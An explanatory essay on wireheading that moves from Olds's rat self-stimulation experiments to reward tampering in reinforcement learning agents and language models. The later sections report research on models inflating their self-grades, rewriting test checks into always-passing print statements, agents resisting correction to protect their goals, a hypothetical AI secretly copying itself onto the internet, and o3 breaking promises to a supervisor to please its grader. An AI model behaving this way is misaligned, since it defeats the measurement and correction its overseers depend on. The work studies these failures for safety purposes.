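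AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, explains wireheading by imagining a counter in an agent's head that measures how satisfied the agent is. The agent wireheads if something increases the counter directly while the agent's goals remain unmet.

### How the retellings differ from the experiments

The rats usually appear in these discussions as a short warning. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, take the warning most literally. They fear that new drugs, implants and other ways of stimulating the brain could lead to an epidemic larger than the American opioid crisis. Their account of the rats differs from the others mainly in the cause of death:

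| Account | What happened to the rats |
|---|---|
| HedWeb | Pressed in a frenzy, then died of starvation, self-neglect and a collapse of the immune system |
| Yampolskiy | Lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and died early |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Died of exhaustion, though experimenters often stopped before then to examine the brain |
| AISafety.info | In some cases, pressed until they died of hunger or thirst |
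| Pearce | Pressed 7,000 times an hour until they died of self-neglect |

The electrodes, the lever and the very high rates of pressing are real. Some rats did starve themselves, but none of these accounts mentions the one-hour feeding schedule or says that the starving rats all had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle. AISafety.info comes closest to the evidence by saying that only some of the rats died.

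Several details are wrong or come from different experiments. Pearce's figure of 7,000 presses an hour matches the highest rate in Olds's 1958 paper and doesn't come from the starvation experiments. Yampolskiy's claim about sleep conflicts with Olds's report that a rat slept after pressing for 26 hours. The starvation experiments didn't test the rats' interest in sex. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for rats that pressed a lever for cocaine until they starved, but that paper was about electric current.

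Yampolskiy's references show one way such details were lost. For the claims that rats stimulated themselves without rest and crossed an electrified grid, he cites a 2012 page by Pearce instead of Olds's papers. He also repeats Pearce's claim that direct stimulation doesn't cause tolerance. Pearce was writing to persuade people that suffering could be abolished, and had little reason to discuss feeding schedules.

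Most of the accounts also assume that the rats enjoyed themselves. Yampolskiy refers to "pleasure shocks" and AISafety.info to a "pleasure button". Olds encouraged this reading by writing about "pleasure centres", including in the title of *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. Of these accounts, only Pearce's revised essay clearly describes the rats as wanting the stimulation without enjoying it.

The arguments about AI depend only on the possibility that an agent will learn to trigger its reward signal without doing the task that the signal was meant to encourage. Olds and Milner's rats are a fair illustration of this, even if they felt no pleasure and none of them starved. Yampolskiy himself says that we shouldn't equate a machine's pursuit of reward with human pleasure-seeking, because he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain.

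The missing details matter much more for Turchin and Denkenberger. They fear that people will be unable to stop, and write that wireheading "is not self-limiting". But Valenstein and Beer's rat survived 20 days of unlimited access to stimulation, and other rats worked for much less stimulation when each burst took more presses. The scale of any epidemic would therefore depend on how easily people could get stimulation and what else they could do.

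Turchin and Denkenberger have better evidence in Portenoy's patient with the thalamic electrode, who sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. But one patient being treated for severe pain is weak evidence of how many healthy people would react the same way.

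## Wireheading in artificial agents trained on reward

The comparison between a rat at a lever and a machine depends on reinforcement learning, which trains a program with numerical rewards. At each step the program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more reward over time. The designer picks a source of rewards, such as a sensor, a piece of code or a human judge, so that the rewards reflect success at a task like winning at chess. An agent wireheads when it takes control of the reward signal instead of doing the task.

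### Where researchers draw the line

Reward hacking is a broader concept than wireheading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first defined it formally as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward and, as a result, doing poorly on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward.

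*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as one type of reward hacking. In most reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but the designer has measured the wrong thing, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement. The two need different remedies, since a better reward function won't help if the agent can overwrite the function's output.

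Others divide the subject differently. *Against Proxy*, a recent philosophy paper, lists reward hacking and wireheading as separate worries. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "reward tampering" and distinguish two forms of it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can change the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or feed that program false information, as in Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Behzadan and colleagues define wireheading so broadly that it includes most reward hacking, and *Wireheading*, a reference page from the online forum LessWrong, extends the word to cocaine and gambling.

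Some cases are hard to classify under any of these definitions. Africa and Ting mention a robot hand that learned to move between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object, and they class this as ordinary reward hacking. But Everitt and colleagues count placing a picture in front of a camera as tampering with the reward function's input, and the robot hand did much the same thing.

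### A switch three steps away

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 0.5 for every step it spends cleaning. A switch three steps away sets its reward to 1 forever, but the robot earns nothing on the way there. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The switch is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 once the robot reaches it, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from three steps away. A robot that plans ahead and maximizes the signal will therefore walk to the switch and stop cleaning permanently.

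A less patient robot will keep cleaning. Both values include the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the switch is worth more only if γ³ is greater than 0.5, which means a discount factor above about 0.79:

| Discount factor | Value of cleaning | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 0.79 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.29 |
| 0.99 | 50.00 | 97.03 |

The threshold exists only because the robot has to give up three steps of reward to reach the switch. Africa and Ting prove that if an agent can tamper at any moment, and tampering always yields more reward than the task, then tampering is the better choice at every discount factor. With the numbers above, a robot that could tamper at any moment would lose 0.5 reward for each step it waited and gain nothing in return.

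All this assumes the robot knows about the switch. A robot that learns only from rewards it has already received might never find it. Suppose it usually keeps to its routine but, on one step in twenty, moves in a random one of four directions. It will then make the three correct moves in a row about once in 500,000 attempts. Until it does, it can't learn what the switch is worth, however patient it is.

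A robot could also know about the switch and leave it alone if it scored the predicted result of each plan by its present goal of clean rooms. It would correctly predict that using the switch would bring a reward of 1 forever, but it would score that plan at zero because no rooms would get cleaned. Omohundro's chess program would leave its record of wins alone for the same reason.

### A demonstration and two proposals

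*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, presents a signal-maximizing planner that runs in a web browser. It approximates AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. In one demonstration, the agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every observation comes with the largest reward the software can handle, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the second tile is within that range, then heads straight for it. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

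The demonstration illustrates the theory but doesn't test how likely wireheading is in practice, because Aslanides built both the tile and an agent that could foresee its effect.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence of what its designer values. The agent starts with several candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every state of the world, and gives each candidate a probability. It updates these probabilities based on the rewards it receives.

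This isn't enough by itself, as Everitt and Hutter show with a chess example. An agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct rule, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the opposite rule, under which losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will become certain that losing is good, because only the opposite rule fits that report. It can foresee this, so it expects a value of 1 from losing and 0 from the neutral position, and it chooses to lose.

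Their solution restricts which actions the agent may take. For any state it might reach, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward an accurate sensor would report. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree. The agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, but an accurate sensor would report 1 with a probability of only 1/3, so rigging the sensor is forbidden. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

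Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward signal. An ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state with the highest possible reward signal. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with accurate sensors.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, that at least one action is permitted, and that the agent won't damage its sensors by accident. The designer also has to supply the candidate utility functions and their starting probabilities, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter called the work a tentative starting point. They also thought a reward-maximizer would enter Nozick's experience machine, while an agent that values states of the world would not.

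In a paper that first appeared in 2019, Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of cause and effect, with arrows running from an agent's actions to its rewards. The agent may have a reason to change the reward function only if a path from an action to a reward passes through that function.

Their main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the payments itself by stepping on certain tiles. What it does depends on how it plans:

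| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function, and foresees that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and ignores the possibility of a change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

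The robot that left the switch alone could be like either of the last two agents. An agent that protects its present goal won't wirehead, but if the goal is wrong, it may also resist correction.

The good result in the last row depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has. The first assumption could easily fail. For example, if people or other machines can inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. To deal with false information, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. None of these designs helps a designer decide what to reward.

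### Addiction in a game of Snake

In 2018 Behzadan and colleagues tried to reproduce Redish's account of addiction in a learning agent. They used the game Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but lengthened the snake much more, which made it harder to survive and collect later rewards.

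The agents trained on an 8-by-8 grid. In one version the drug did nothing. In another it was worth 1.5 seeds and added four squares to the snake, and in a third it was worth six seeds and added eight squares. The agents scored best when the drug did nothing. In the other two versions they ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment only weakly supports the theory behind it. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition under which an agent should prefer the drug, and wrote that the third version met it, but by their own formula the drug would have had to be worth more than 55 seeds. The drug also lacked the feature that makes Redish's model unusual, a prediction error that the agent can never learn away. It gave a fixed reward, which the agent could learn to expect like any other. The agents' poor scores suggest that they hadn't found the best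 long-term strategy, which often happens in reinforcement learning without anything like addiction.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of language models, and sometimes a model grades its own. In a paper first released in November 2025, Africa and Ting tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence.

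Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model answered, graded its answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself in the same way, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. Models in a control condition gave no grades and were rewarded for accuracy.

The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy score stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average, but they also did so by about 0.55 when they had no effect on reward. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 points of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a good summary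 a low score.

The gap was much smaller for film reviews, about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of its answers right, so a model can wirehead and learn the task at the same time.

The models didn't need to understand how their training worked. Training made high grades more likely because they brought high rewards, similar to how the simplest habit theory explains a rat's pressing. Unlike the robot in the corridor, the models also had a chance to tamper on every round. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement will produce wireheading when tampering is this easy, but it doesn't show that a model would look for a way to tamper.

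*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar setup for programming tasks. The researchers let models rewrite the test function that scored their code, and during training the models replaced real checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers allowed this so they could study the behaviour, and noted that withholding access is a simpler option for developers.

### Agents that reset their own needs

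Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a limit on the total reward available from tampering makes tampering harmless. The test used a reward that closely resembles Hull's drive reduction. The agent has three needs that grow over time, and it relieves them by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Its drive is the sum of the squares of these needs, and any fall in the drive is a reward.

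Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent that lets its needs grow and then relieves them only regains the reward it lost. Its total from changes in drive over an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive, which is at most 0.75. It can earn up to about 1 more by completing the task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set all their needs to zero. Across four versions of the task, agents succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of the 20 with it.

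The clearest comparison comes from one version of the first task, with 20 runs for each condition:

| Reward during training | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset action | 20 |
| Same, with a free reset | 1 |
| Same, with a reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
| Same, with a reset costing 0.1 | 20 |
| Same, with a reset costing 1 | 20 |

The agents abandoned the task, though they could have earned more reward by finishing it. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn a discounted reward of at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

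The agents also didn't use the reset action compulsively. They used it on 6–27% of steps, depending on the version, whereas an agent choosing at random would use it on 14%. Their behaviour generally stayed close to random, and Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. Their needs were already near zero, so perhaps picking up the key and opening the door brought too little relief to guide them towards the goal. But that can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs at all did much better.

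Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would keep tampering and neglect the task even when a reset carried a penalty of 0.1. This result is encouraging because it suggests that a modest penalty can be enough to prevent that behavior, at least in a simple grid.

Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in text versions of some well-known grid tasks for AI safety. According to Metoyer, reinforcement learning locked these agents into strategies that earned high reward early on, before they had discovered safer ones. Making the agents' choices slightly more random had no effect, and making them much more random made training unstable.

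### Does reward become the agent's goal?

In the formal proposals, the agents that pursue the reward signal do so because their designers define them as maximizing it. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" to mean any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward maximization is a poor description of the agents that training produces or, in his phrase, that reward is not the optimization target. *Two notions of a goal* is one of many replies to him.

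Turner argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. If the robot later finds out that the button delivers reward, its training has given it no reason to press the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

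Turner argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that most people's main goal. When a robot is rewarded for tidying, reward and tidying always go together during training, so selecting for one also selects for the other.

Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, and he agreed that AIXI would wirehead. He also accepted that an agent who pressed the button by chance early in training could learn to press it again, roughly as Olds's rats did after stepping on the pedal by accident. He advised keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing it would do.

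Critics thought he had drawn the exceptions too narrowly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, regards reward as the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about words, because a training algorithm can be designed to increase reward while the policy it produces aims at something else. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting are separate only in an agent whose training has ended. Any new reward can change the aims of an agent that keeps learning, as humans do, so Turner's robot, if it kept learning, would be safe only as long as it stayed away from the button.

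Language models create another difficulty because they are trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner's robot starts with no knowledge of reward, but in a language model, reinforcement learning could strengthen existing concepts of it. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal. He also points out that most of what researchers call reward hacking, such as writing code that works only for the test cases, doesn't involve tampering with the reward signal itself.

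### What the brain can tell us

People on both sides of the debate over whether agents trained on reward will wirehead cite brains as evidence. In *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022), Leo Gao argued that whatever determines whether humans wirehead also determines whether reinforcement learning agents do. If he is right, people's attachment to their families or work shows that a learner can care about things other than its reward signal.

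Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed the most detailed comparison between artificial agents and the brain. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a part that learns during an animal's lifetime and a mostly hardwired part that provides goals and reward signals. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* summarizes his view that the cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem are the source of all human motivation, including concern for others. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he compares such a system to an agent with desires.

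Byrnes and Turner both think reward shapes what an agent comes to want, but Byrnes puts more weight on the design of the reward function. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he worries about an AI in a laboratory that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it could get away with it, then gather power and resources to pursue its goals. That AI might have no interest in its reward signal, so an agent that doesn't wirehead can still be dangerous.

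The self-stimulation experiments fit parts of both accounts. Byrnes places the source of reward in the hypothalamus, where Olds found some of his most effective electrode sites. An electrode there could bypass the brain's normal checks on what deserves a reward, and the part of the brain that learns would then make the rat want the lever. This explanation combines the teaching and wanting theories and doesn't require the rat to feel pleasure. But the hypothalamus contains passing fibres as well as its own cells, so an electrode's location doesn't show where the reward signal starts. If the convergence model is right, there is also more than one such signal.

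Turner's account is closest to the idea that dopamine is a teaching signal. In Millard and colleagues' experiment, the results from slower stimulation suggest that an animal can learn from a signal without the signal becoming its goal, as Turner would expect. The results from faster stimulation suggest that a strong artificial signal can become a goal for an animal that has experienced it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

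To test whether a language model pursues reward, researchers can change what it believes is rewarded, which is hard to do with rats. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents showed a model acting on them.

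The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

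The method resembles a devaluation test because the experimenters changed an action's expected value without rewarding or punishing the action. If the model had a fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises, the figures in both columns should have been similar. The late version changed its behaviour to match what it predicted the grader would reward, even when this went against its developers' stated wishes.

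Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that have no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed relatively little. Training also had a large effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and versions that had already learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

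Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so it had apparently been using that representation to earn reward.

These findings seriously challenge the idea that reward only shapes habits, at least for language models that know they are being graded. They challenge Turner's narrower prediction less. A model might follow the grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because approval helps it achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals, and the test can't distinguish these motives. The promise-breaking test also gave the models no way to alter the grader, so it doesn't show whether a model that works this hard for a good score would tamper with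 it given the chance.
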